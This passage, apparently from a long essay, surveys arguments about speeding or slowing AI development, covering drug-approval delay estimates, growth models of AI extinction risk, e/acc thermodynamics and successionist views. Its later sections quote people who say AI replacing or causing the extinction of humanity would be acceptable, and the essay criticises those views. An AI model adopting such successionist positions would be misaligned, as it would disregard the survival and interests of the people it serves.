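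This weaker claim matters for AI. A safety evaluation that costs ten million dollars is a minor expense for a company that spends billions on its models, but it could bankrupt a start-up. The claim also strengthens Karpf's question about why the leading companies should police themselves. But a rule that benefits incumbents can also protect the public, and capture can leave rules too weak if companies prefer them that way. The theory is a reason to look closely at who designs a rule and to exempt small firms where possible, but not a reason to have no rules.

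### Counting the cost of drug delay

Regulators also have a bias toward delay that does not depend on lobbying. If they approve a bad drug, its victims appear in newspapers, but if they withhold a good one, the people who die without it usually never learn that it could have saved them. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore take too long to approve drugs. Free-market economists have tried for decades to count these unseen deaths, mostly by studying the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

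Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, calculated that delaying all new drugs by a year would cause 37,000 to 76,000 deaths per decade. With the help of medical experts, he estimated that drugs had lowered the annual American death rate by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people between 1950 and 1977, or about 19 to 38 per 100,000 each decade. In a population of roughly 200 million, each decade's new drugs were therefore saving 37,000 to 76,000 lives a year, and a one-year delay would have lost one year of that benefit. Leaving out tuberculosis, for which the main breakthrough came before 1950, lowers the estimate to between 32,000 and 65,000.

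| Delay in approving new drugs | Estimated lives lost per decade |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 21,000–51,000 |
| 12 months | 32,000–76,000 |
| 19 months | 51,000–120,000 |

The 8 and 19 months are reported average approval times for important new drugs in the early 1980s. Gieringer compared these losses with the worst drug accidents since 1950. Thalidomide, a tranquilliser that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, might have harmed another 10,000 to 19,000 in the United States if the FDA had approved it. Two other disasters of the 1960s might each have caused up to 10,000 American casualties. Together, the three would have exceeded the lowest estimate of the losses from a decade of delay, but fallen far short of the highest. Gieringer also thinks the FDA avoided the thalidomide disaster largely by luck, since 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal the drug's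 effects.

He admits that his method may exaggerate the harm from delay. Drugs for high blood pressure were little used for years after approval, until public campaigns encouraged people to take them, so approving them a year earlier might not have saved a full year's worth of lives. Most of the measured benefit also came from drugs approved before 1962, when delays were short. The estimate is a projection from past progress, and nobody has counted the actual victims. On the other hand, it leaves out crippling illness and drugs that companies never developed.

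Gieringer's best case is timolol, a heart drug. In November 1981, the FDA approved it for preventing second heart attacks, seven months after a study suggested that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. At that rate, the delay led to about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. Gieringer gets a much higher figure, 45,000 to 70,000, by counting from 1974, when the first clinical evidence for drugs of this type appeared. Counting from then makes sense only if that preliminary evidence should have been enough for approval. For this purpose, doctors could also have legally prescribed a similar drug that was already on sale, though few liked to do so without official approval.

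Drugs that companies never develop are harder still to count. Peltzman estimated in 1974 that a 1962 law requiring proof that drugs work cost consumers $350 million to $450 million, against benefits of $100 million. But he blamed the law for the entire fall in new drugs, even though the fall began some months before the law took effect and also occurred abroad. Chorniy, Blair and Bailey (2020) reported in *FDA Drug Review Reforms* that a three-month delay is associated with one fewer drug in development for the disease concerned. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, two economists quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, consider the 1962 law a greater disaster than thalidomide.

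Faster drug review can also do harm. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in exchange the agency worked to deadlines. Mary Olson of Tulane University found in *The risk we bear* that drugs approved between 1990 and 2001 had more serious adverse reactions if they were reviewed faster, even after allowing for how widely doctors prescribed them and how ill the patients were. Drugs approved just before a deadline were up to seven times more likely to receive the FDA's most severe safety warning, according to research described in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Neither finding shows that faster review does more harm than good. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* argues that a few hundred extra deaths from bad drugs would be worth accepting if good ones saved thousands.

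The evidence supports the warning that caution can cause deaths nobody attributes to it, though the estimates are too rough to say how many. Delaying drugs can plausibly kill more people than drug accidents do, because even the worst accident harmed only thousands of people and doctors could then stop using the drug. An accident with AI may not be limited in these ways. Gieringer proposed selling unapproved drugs with clear warnings and letting patients choose, but the babies harmed by thalidomide had no say in whether their mothers took it.

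### Free-market proposals for AI

In the spring of 2025, MultiState was tracking 986 AI bills across the fifty states. Thierer and other free-market writers feared that developers would face dozens of conflicting laws and supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. The House passed a ten-year version in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The proposal partly conflicts with the philosophy behind it. AIER quotes Postrel saying that dynamists prefer competing sets of rules, and fifty states trying different laws looks like the sort of experiment she recommends. Supporters of a moratorium can reply that the states would not be separate experiments, because a company that sells one model nationwide may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. California could end up regulating users in Montana. This reply is fair for rules about how companies train models,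 but weaker for rules about how a state's own hospitals or police use them.

Other writers in this tradition accept some oversight of the most capable systems. In 2025 Dean Ball, a former researcher at the Mercatus Center, the free-market institute that published Thierer's book, proposed that the government authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that joined would gain some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competing certifiers could learn faster than a single agency, as Hayek would expect. But they would also have a reason to be lenient with the developers who pay them, so the government would still have to be competent enough to notice when a certifier was too lenient.

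## The case from economic growth, and what future generations change

Most people who want faster technology point to the benefits technology has already brought, though a libertarian could defend the freedom to invent even if inventions had never made anybody richer. In 1800, roughly four in ten children died before the age of five, and today about one in 27 does. Average income has risen more than tenfold over the same period, with the earliest and largest gains in the countries that industrialised first.

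Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in income. Suppose two countries start with an income of $20,000 per person, and one grows at 1 percent a year while the other grows at 2 percent. After ten years the second is only about 10 percent richer. After a century, income per person is $54,000 in the first country and $145,000 in the second. A policy that lowered the second country's growth rate by one percentage point might seem almost harmless from one election to the next, but after a century it would leave income more than 60 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

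### Why growth might matter most

The economist Tyler Cowen builds a moral theory on this arithmetic in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). He points out that if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, it would have been no richer in 1990 than Mexico was. Because Cowen thinks people in the future matter as much as people today, he concludes that a small permanent rise in growth does more good than almost anything else a government could do. He wants governments to maximise growth as long as they respect basic human rights. His measure of wealth includes leisure and a healthy environment. He also insists that growth be sustainable and asks how to make civilisation more stable as well as richer, so a boom that ended in catastrophe would not meet his standard.

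The compounding argument is easy to misapply to AI. Getting the same AI five years sooner would make an economy growing at 2 percent about 10 percent larger in every later year than it would otherwise have been, but it would not permanently raise the growth rate. That benefit would be large, but much smaller than the gap between $54,000 and $145,000.

The physicist David Deutsch gives a more general reason for optimism in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that problems are inevitable but soluble, because people can bring about any physical change that the laws of nature allow if they know how. On this view, when people fail to cure a disease or deflect an asteroid, they fail because they lack knowledge. Deutsch dislikes precaution because he thinks a society that avoids everything not known to be safe will stop learning and eventually meet a danger it knows nothing about.

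But a problem can be soluble without anyone solving it in time. Smallpox was always preventable in Deutsch's sense, yet it killed people for thousands of years before anyone had a vaccine. If controlling a superintelligence is a soluble problem, someone still has to solve it before anyone switches one on. Speeding up research on controlling superintelligence and research on building it equally need not change which finishes first.

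In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen (2023), whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, argues that growth comes only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations are levelling off and resources are limited, he concludes that technology is the only lasting source. He believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", so he wants to speed technology up deliberately, especially AI, which he regards as a universal problem solver. He writes that slowing AI will cause deaths that the technology could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder".

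Slowing a life-saving technology leads to more deaths if nothing else changes. But Andreessen never estimates the chance that AI causes a disaster, and he lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology. If slowing AI would prevent a catastrophe, by his reasoning the people who refused to slow it would be the murderers. Few of those who praise the manifesto would call someone a murderer for buying a boat instead of donating vaccines. Calling the delay murder also ignores this usual distinction between killing people and failing to save them.

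Andreessen makes a better argument when he cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors capture only about 2 percent of the value their technology creates. The rest goes to everyone else, so markets on their own probably produce too little innovation, which is a good reason to subsidise research. But a company that kept 2 percent of the benefits of an AI system would also bear only a tiny share of the loss if the system killed everyone, so it would have too little reason to be careful.

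Some economists deny that rich countries need more growth. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that extra income does little for wellbeing once people's needs are met, and that growth remains closely tied to energy and material use. They add that an economy devoted to endless growth would train its AI to pursue growth too, possibly at humanity's expense. This doesn't necessarily follow, because a profit-seeking company can train a model to refuse profitable requests, and several do. Their point about income is partly right. Surveys generally find that satisfaction keeps rising with income, but that a rich person's income must double to produce the gain a poor person would get from a much smaller sum. Economists call this diminishing returns, and it greatly affects how much risk is worth taking.

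### A second of delay, and ten million years

If future people count fully, as Cowen believes, the case for haste seems overwhelming at first. Advanced technology might one day let people settle other stars, and Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to estimate how many lives a delay in settling them would prevent.

Bostrom starts with the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. A civilisation that surrounded one star with computers could perhaps perform 10⁴² operations a second, while a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. If a simulated brain would be a person, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ people at once. If each lives for a century, every second of delay loses the chance of roughly 10²⁹ lives. Bostrom also gives an estimate without simulations, which assumes ten billion biological humans per star and still puts the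 loss at more than ten trillion lives per second.

Even so, Bostrom concludes that someone who wants to maximise the number of good lives should prioritise reducing existential risk over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Suppose the settled supercluster would support the same population for a billion years. Arriving ten million years late would lose 1 percent of the possible lives, which equals the expected loss from a one-percentage-point higher chance of never arriving. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by more than one in a hundred million.

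Bostrom's rule would require faster progress if that made humanity safer, so it is not an argument for going slowly. The rule also depends on giving the distant future nearly full weight. In the person-affecting version, speed matters much more, because people now alive may die of old age while they wait for new technology.

A less obvious assumption is that humanity will be fairly safe once it gets through the present danger. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this, as Harris (2023) explains in *Summary: High risk, low reward*. If every century carried a 20 percent risk of extinction, forever, humanity could expect to last about five more centuries. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 19 percent would add 1 percent of that, or about five years. On Bostrom's assumptions, the same cut was worth ten million years. Estimates that large depend on the period of danger ending, so anyone who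 uses them to argue against haste has to believe that it will.

### When sooner also means shorter

Most writing on progress never mentions the end of humanity. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord shows why that end matters. He asks what would happen if science, wealth, laws and morals all suddenly moved one year ahead of schedule and stayed a year ahead. Because life has generally been improving, nearly every later year would be better than it would otherwise have been. But humanity will end eventually, and the value of the head start depends on what causes that end.

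Suppose a civilisation lasts ten periods and its quality of life rises steadily from 1 to 10, for a total of 55. If it skips ahead by one period but an external event, such as the death of the sun, still ends it on the original date, its quality of life runs from 2 to 11, for a total of 65. If the civilisation instead ends because its own progress eventually leads it to invent something that destroys it, the end also comes one period earlier. Its quality of life then runs from 2 to 10, for a total of 54, so it loses the first period and gains nothing. Ord compares this to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

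Economists often miss the problem because they assume that progress continues forever or because they discount future wellbeing. In the example, a discount of 10 percent per period would make the shorter history look better, since most of the loss comes at the end. Ord finds this troubling because it defends progress only by giving less weight to the people who bear the loss.

Technology could postpone humanity's end by protecting against natural disasters, but the benefit is small because natural extinction risk appears to be below one in 870,000 per year. Ord calls himself an advocate for progress and does not claim that advancing it is bad or that stagnation would be better. He thinks whether advancing progress is good depends on a question that almost nobody who writes about progress tries to answer.

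In Ord's bad case, AI will end humanity whenever someone builds it, so by building it a year sooner, humanity would lose only one year at today's standard of living. Whether haste changes the probability of that ending matters far more. Ord's thought experiment holds that probability fixed by assuming that everything, including safety research, moves forward together. This assumption does not hold when, for example, a company doubles its training budget.

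### How much risk is wealth worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate, but that each year of using it carries some chance of killing everyone. He asks how long people should keep using it.

The average American consumes about $40,000 a year and, judging by how much people pay to avoid danger, values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times that amount. If AI carries a 1 percent risk of death each year, the expected loss from running it for another year is 6 percent of a year's consumption. Because AI also raises consumption by 10 percent, people should run it. But they value their lives more as they get richer, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the expected loss is 12 percent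 from the beginning, so they should never start. Jones says he made up both risks to illustrate the tradeoff.

How long they should run it depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth diminishes. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. At a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, people should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. Wellbeing may instead approach a ceiling. In a standard version, which economists label γ = 2, each doubling of wealth halves the remaining distance to it. People should then stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction.

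Jones next considers a single risk, taken once at the start, and allows for AI improving health too. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting. In the last two columns, AI also halves the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, raising average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

| How wellbeing rises with wealth | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite wealth, longer lives |
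|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmically | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| Towards a ceiling (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| Towards a ceiling, faster (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The 7.1 percent for infinite wealth is surprisingly low because, with γ = 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of the greatest wellbeing that money could provide. Infinite wealth would add the last seventh, but ordinary growth would eventually supply about half of that anyway, after discounting for the delay. The remaining one-fourteenth is the largest extinction risk worth taking. Longer lives make much more difference because they don't have diminishing returns in the same way, and, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as extinction risk.

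If AI only makes people richer, giving more weight to the future through a lower discount rate makes Jones's society more cautious, and the cutoffs for infinite wealth fall to 3.1 and 0.9 percent. If AI also lengthens lives, the cutoffs rise above 90 percent, because every later generation lives longer too. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births, doubling the lifespan doubles the population, and a society that did not discount the future would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction in exchange for the longer lifespan.

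These figures are easy to misuse because they compare using a risky AI with never using it. In the model, a society that waits gives up the 200-year lives forever, whereas a real society could get them later. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until further safety work no longer lowers the risk, and only then apply the cutoffs. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of a pause, and a correction from August 2025 finds that pausing is best in some cases.

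How much risk people should accept also varies from person to person. With logarithmic wellbeing, someone who consumes a fifth as much as the average American values a year of life at about 4.4 times annual consumption. That person should accept the AI with a 2 percent annual risk that the average American should refuse. A cautious policy that suits rich countries may therefore make poor people give up more than they would choose to, although most of the extinction risk would also come from companies they cannot influence.

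### The danger of standing still

In Jones's model, a world that refuses AI faces no existential risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, thinks this leaves out half of the problem, because the world already has nuclear weapons and laboratories that can alter viruses. In *The Risks of Stagnation* he writes that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". He had drafted a model of the idea by 2019 and later developed it with the economist Philip Trammell.

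*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with state risk, the danger of living with a given level of technology. If that danger is 0.1 percent a year and never falls, humanity has about a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years and almost none of surviving ten thousand. Stopping technology at such a level therefore makes catastrophe certain in the long run. Survival is possible only if later technology makes the world much safer, and in that case faster progress helps because people spend less time at each dangerous stage. For example, a stage with a 0.2 percent annual risk carries a total risk of about 10 percent if it lasts 50 years, but about 5 percent if it lasts 25.

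Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that later stages would be safer because richer societies spend more on safety. At first, a society values extra consumption enough to accept dangerous inventions. As it gets richer, further consumption matters less and survival matters more, so it gives up some consumption to reduce the risk. The annual risk therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, which some forms of pollution have followed. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that in Aschenbrenner's original model, faster growth can make each year more dangerous and still be safer overall, because there are fewer dangerous years.

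In their main illustration, the risk today is 0.1 percent a year, the economy could grow at 2 percent, and the risk starts to fall about 25 years from now. Humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving. If technology jumps ten years ahead, that chance rises by about 0.7 percentage points, because the world skips ten years with a total risk of roughly 1 percent. They chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the 65 percent is not a forecast.

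This result also depends on diminishing returns. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that long-run survival is possible in their model only if γ is above 1, which means that wellbeing approaches a ceiling as people get richer. Jones's case for caution rests on the same assumption. When money stops adding much to wellbeing, people should refuse to risk their lives for more money, and they should also spend more of what they have on protection. Society can buy protection in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, and getting rich sooner lets it start doing so sooner, whereas in Jones's model its only option is to switch off the dangerous technology.

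The result for state risk applies only when everything that affects the risk speeds up together. In one of the paper's examples, dangerous technology speeds up while protective measures improve on their own schedule. With one choice of numbers, the acceleration reduces the chance of survival from about 14 percent to zero. People who want to slow AI generally think AI fits this example, with systems improving faster than anyone is learning to control them.

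The model also assumes that somebody sensible sets policy for the whole world. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of an early draft, objects that a country may build dangerous technology because it fears being conquered, however rich it is. The Cold War supports the objection, since the two strongest powers built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. AI companies that keep racing for fear of a competitor are in a similar position. Thorstad adds that the worst risks may come more from technology than from consumption, so consuming less might not reduce them much.

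Finally, the danger may come from developing a technology rather than from living with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. If each new experiment carries a fixed chance of disaster, running the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. But if running two experiments at once is more than twice as dangerous as running them one after the other, perhaps because the same few people have to check both, speeding up increases the total risk. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

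2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay from a business newsletter, treats this as proof that pausing does not reduce danger. But the safest growth rate can be above zero and still below the current one. A pause in training the most capable AI systems would also leave most of the economy growing, including the parts that make vaccines and detect new viruses.

A rough calculation helps to compare the two models. Suppose a safe superintelligence would end all other existential risks, and that those risks add up to 0.1 percent a year. Having it ten years sooner then avoids about one percentage point of risk. If rushing adds more than one percentage point to the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone, humanity is less likely to survive. People like Hubinger, who put the risk from AI above 10 percent, therefore have reason to favor waiting if they believe ten more years of work would remove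 a tenth of that risk. Someone who thinks AI is nearly harmless, or that nuclear war is likely in the next few decades, can reasonably use the same calculation to favor going faster.

### Barnett against the longtermist argument

Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most morally. Its best-known argument for delaying AI comes from *Astronomical Waste*. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, rejects that argument and favours acceleration.

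Barnett objects first that nobody can predict such distant effects. Experts disagree even about what a housing rule will do over the next twenty years. No government would accept a devastating war because someone had calculated that its benefits over a billion years would outweigh the harm, and Barnett thinks a similar argument for a harmful delay of AI deserves no more trust. He does accept Bostrom's reasoning about a giant asteroid, because the asteroid would kill everyone and its long-run effects are therefore easy to predict.

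Barnett's case therefore depends mostly on a second claim, that extinction caused by AI would differ from extinction caused by an asteroid because the AI systems would survive and might build a civilisation of their own. He thinks that civilisation could be as valuable as ours, so the loss would be eight billion lives, which would be terrible but far smaller than the loss of all future value.

Critics reply that this is a very strong claim to make without evidence. People share most of their values with their children, but have no similar reason to expect AI to share them. Barnett answers that AI systems learn from human writing, and that their civilisation could turn out better or worse than ours. Bostrom's definition of existential risk already covers the bad possibility, since a universe full of machines that feel nothing would have permanently lost most of its potential. Uncertainty alone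 does little to help Barnett. If there is a 10 percent chance that the successors would be worthless, and they would otherwise be exactly as good as humans, avoiding one percentage point of risk is worth a million years of delay instead of ten million. To avoid this conclusion, he has to argue that the chance of their being better than us is large enough to balance the chance of their being worse.

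Barnett's argument is stronger when he asks defenders of delay to show that it would permanently improve the future. A ten-year delay does very little for future generations if AI is just as dangerous when it arrives.

Barnett would then weigh only the interests of people now alive, which leaves him open to some delay. He would accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people might die while waiting for cures. About 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by roughly 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as were lost by waiting. One critic accepted this arithmetic and expected a year's delay to cut the risk by more than that. Barnett expects a much smaller reduction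 because he thinks people make technologies safe mainly by using them and fixing what goes wrong.

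## The case from evolution, thermodynamics and AI successors

Nearly every argument so far, including Barnett's, appeals to some benefit to people. A few writers appeal instead to the way capitalism reinforces itself, the physics of energy, or the happiness of minds that nobody has built yet. They have had more influence than one would expect of so small a group. Andreessen's manifesto, which argues mainly from growth, lists Nick Land and both founders of e/acc among its "patron saints".

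### Land and the process nobody steers

Land's theory starts from the difference between negative and positive feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback to limit change, turning the heating off when the room gets too hot. Positive feedback amplifies change, and Land thinks modern capitalism is the greatest example of it. A firm that spends its profits on better machines earns larger profits and buys better machines still, and its competitors must do the same or go under. In Land's account, this ends in a technological singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves too quickly for people to follow. He wrote in a 1994 essay that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future," which he did not mean as a warning.

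On this view, laws, unions and welfare states can only slow the process. Land later became a founding thinker of the Dark Enlightenment, a movement against democracy and equality, partly because he thinks elected governments sacrifice long-run technical progress to give voters what they want now.

The claim that nobody steers technology is partly right, because competition pushes firms into things none of them would choose alone. But governments have sometimes steered profitable technologies. Under a treaty signed in 1987, they phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Land also thinks that nobody *should* steer technology, but he gives little argument for this beyond contempt for the idea that human purposes matter. A reader who believed his forecast but did not already admire the process would look for ways to slow or stop it.

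Left accelerationists want human purposes to direct technology. In a 2013 manifesto, Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek argued that capitalism holds technology back, and that a planned and heavily automated economy could free people from much of their work. They criticized the existing left as too attached to community, nature and limits. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) replies that they largely swapped a fear of technology for a love of it. He thinks the left version has faded while Land's ideas survive in e/acc.

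### The doctrine of e/acc

The founders of e/acc give Land's process a foundation in physics. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turns it into entropy, which here means roughly waste heat.
2. Life arose in this way, and it replicates because more copies use up free energy faster.
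3. Intelligence is the same kind of adaptation on a shorter timescale, since it helps living things find resources.
4. States and companies are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
5. Such a system adapts best when its parts vary widely and nobody controls it from the top.
6. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" by speeding up the growth of civilisation, and should eventually move intelligence into non-biological bodies that can reach the energy beyond the solar system.

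Only the last step is about what people should do, but much of the argument's political force comes from the fifth. That step rests on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. Fitness here means success in leaving offspring, so the theorem cannot show that the result is good. Selection also needs survivors, so it has the same weakness as Hayek's trial and error when a single failure could end everything. O'Neill and colleagues find this faith in markets more worrying than the faith in technology, because it leaves a twenty-first-century technology to an economic system from the eighteenth century.

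### What England's physics shows

The physics behind the first step is real. Jeremy England, who developed it at MIT, called it dissipative adaptation. It starts from a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999, which compares the chance of a process with the chance of the same process running backwards:

P(backward) / P(forward) = e^(−Q/kT)

If a process gives off heat Q equal to 10 kT, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, its reverse is about 22,000 times less likely. A pool ball that rolls to a stop releases vastly more heat than that into the cloth, which is why nobody has ever seen the cloth cool down and push the ball back.

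Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, used this result to compare two outcomes, A and B, that could develop from the same starting state while an outside force drives the system:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = ΔS + ΔR + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. S is internal entropy, which is higher when more arrangements of the atoms produce the outcome. R is the logarithm of the chance of going back to the start, which reflects the height of the barriers along the way. Ψ is the average heat given off in reaching the outcome, divided by kT, and Φ corrects for how much that heat varies between paths. If S and R are equal for both outcomes and the heat varies little between paths, the system more often reaches the outcome that gives off more heat.

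In one of their examples, a particle sits in the middle of three states in a row, with equal barriers on either side. An outside force makes the left-hand state and the left-hand barrier rise and fall together. The particle's jumps to the left happen mostly when that barrier is low, and because the left-hand state is also low then, they give off heat. If the barriers average 10 kT, the particle jumps left about 27 times as often as right. It drifts in the direction that dissipates energy, although nothing in the system is alive or copies itself.

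Jezos and bayeslord drop the condition that all else must be equal. In most real systems it is not, and entropy or high barriers may decide the outcome. Extra heat may achieve nothing, since a driven system can dissipate energy by cycling through the same states. Ψ also measures the heat released on the way to a state, not how much energy the system will capture once it gets there. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (Goettems, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) still calls the idea a hypothesis. It notes that a structure can look adapted because it is good at either absorbing work or avoiding it, and a structure that avoids work is not a model for a civilisation that consumes ever more energy.

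*Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) identifies another gap. Crooks's result favours a path over its own reverse, but not necessarily over a different path from the same starting point. A comment on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes England's 2015 warning that dissipative adaptation "should seem like too simple an idea to be true".

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's derivation and examines what it predicts. Sunlight that misses a leaf heats the soil, so bare ground turns sunlight into heat about as well as a forest does. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but much closer to the Sun, so it dissipates roughly as much solar energy, yet it has no life. To predict whether a planet will develop life, a scientist would have to study its chemistry in detail. The theory also assumes an outside force that feeds energy into the system.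 As far as anyone knows, nothing drives the universe from outside, so the theory does not show that the universe as a whole favours anything.

The physics also doesn't explain why living things replicate. In 2013 England derived a minimum for the entropy that a self-replicating system produces when it makes a copy, based on how fast the replicators grow and decay. Even if correct, this minimum would not imply that producing more entropy helps a system replicate. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that no such universal relation exists. England's formula treats decay as the exact reverse of growth, so that a bacterium would turn back into the nutrients it was made from. Real bacteria break down into waste by a separate process, whose speed doesn't depend on how much entropy growth produces. If the rates of growth and decay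 were both fixed for populations of every size, each act of copying would have to produce infinite entropy.

More dissipation doesn't reliably help living things function well. In *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, Baiesi and Maes (2017) modelled kinesin, a protein that carries cargo around cells and is fuelled by ATP. Dissipation kept rising as ATP increased from 1 to 10 millimolar, but the motor was most efficient at about 3.5 millimolar. A model of a biological clock also kept the most regular time at an intermediate level of dissipation. Maes (2026), in *Entropy and Frenesy*, explains that a driven system's behaviour also depends on how often its parts move and how easily they can reach new states, regardless of direction. A quantum model in *Energetics of self-organization in a dissipative two-site quantum system* (2025) also shows that the best-organised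 result need not take the most work.

Writers still make the stronger claim. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) calls the growth of complex systems one of the "physical imperatives of the universe" and answers "an unequivocal no" to whether we should halt it. It then recommends advanced AI because AI could radically reduce civilisation's heat output. But if nature favours whatever dissipates the most energy, that reduction should count against AI.

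### From what happens to what should happen

Even if physics favoured larger and cleverer civilisations, it would not follow that anyone should help bring them about. David Hume pointed out in 1740 that writers move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. That step needs a moral premise. The deaths of young children before modern medicine were natural, but people were right to prevent them when they could. If the goal were to produce entropy, throwing stars into black holes would achieve more than building AI, because black holes hold nearly all the entropy in the observable universe.

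Laws of nature also hold whether or not anyone supports them. If thermodynamics guarantees the singularity, e/acc has nothing to do and its opponents can do no harm. If thermodynamics only makes the singularity more likely, people can push either way and need a reason to choose. Jezos and bayeslord rely on both readings, since they ask for faith in the process and also complain that regulators slow it down. A defender could say that it is prudent to go along with a strong tendency, but this is good advice only if the tendency leads to an outcome people want.

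The best way to fix the argument is to stop deriving values from physics and simply hold that intelligence or consciousness is good, so more of it is better. Verdon seems to believe something like this. According to a comment on *Based Beff Jezos and the accelerationists*, his reason for not expecting AI to kill everyone is that a world with less consciousness would have lower value. That is a poor reason for a forecast, since terrible things happen all the time, but the value itself is respectable and does not depend on thermodynamics.

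It is hard to accept that intelligence alone has value. A chess program that beats every human has not made the world better merely by playing well. If consciousness is what counts, the value of the machines that spread depends greatly on whether they are conscious. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* dismisses the worry about "zombie" AI, which is highly intelligent but feels nothing, because it holds that such systems would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage. Nothing in England's equations supports this. If conscious experience uses energy without improving performance, competition would tend to remove it.

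The repaired argument also gives much less support to haste. Bostrom's reason for putting survival before speed applies here too. Someone who wants as much consciousness as possible should care far more about whether it spreads and whether it is happy than about when it starts.

### Machines as heirs

The e/acc notes express "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and some people go further and welcome the end of humanity. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace us. The roboticist Hans Moravec presented a gentle version of it in *Mind Children* (1988), describing intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. Parents hope their children will outdo them and expect to die first, so Moravec saw little to mourn in a gradual handover.

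Rich Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, has said more bluntly that "we should not resist succession", according to Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). Asked about AI causing human extinction, Sutton replied that if humans really were holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK". Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly told Elon Musk that digital life is the desirable next step. Musk and the physicist Max Tegmark say Page also called Musk a "speciesist" for wanting to protect humans from it. The philosopher Peter Singer made that word famous by comparing prejudice in favour of one's own species with racism.

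Nobody has good figures for how common such views are. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, guesses that about 5 percent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10 percent because it will be morally better. Fitness is a bad reason, because a plague that killed everyone would have outcompeted us too. Moravec's comparison with children is more appealing, but since children don't usually kill their parents to succeed them, it applies only to a handover in which everyone now alive gets to live out a full life.

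### Barnett on very large populations

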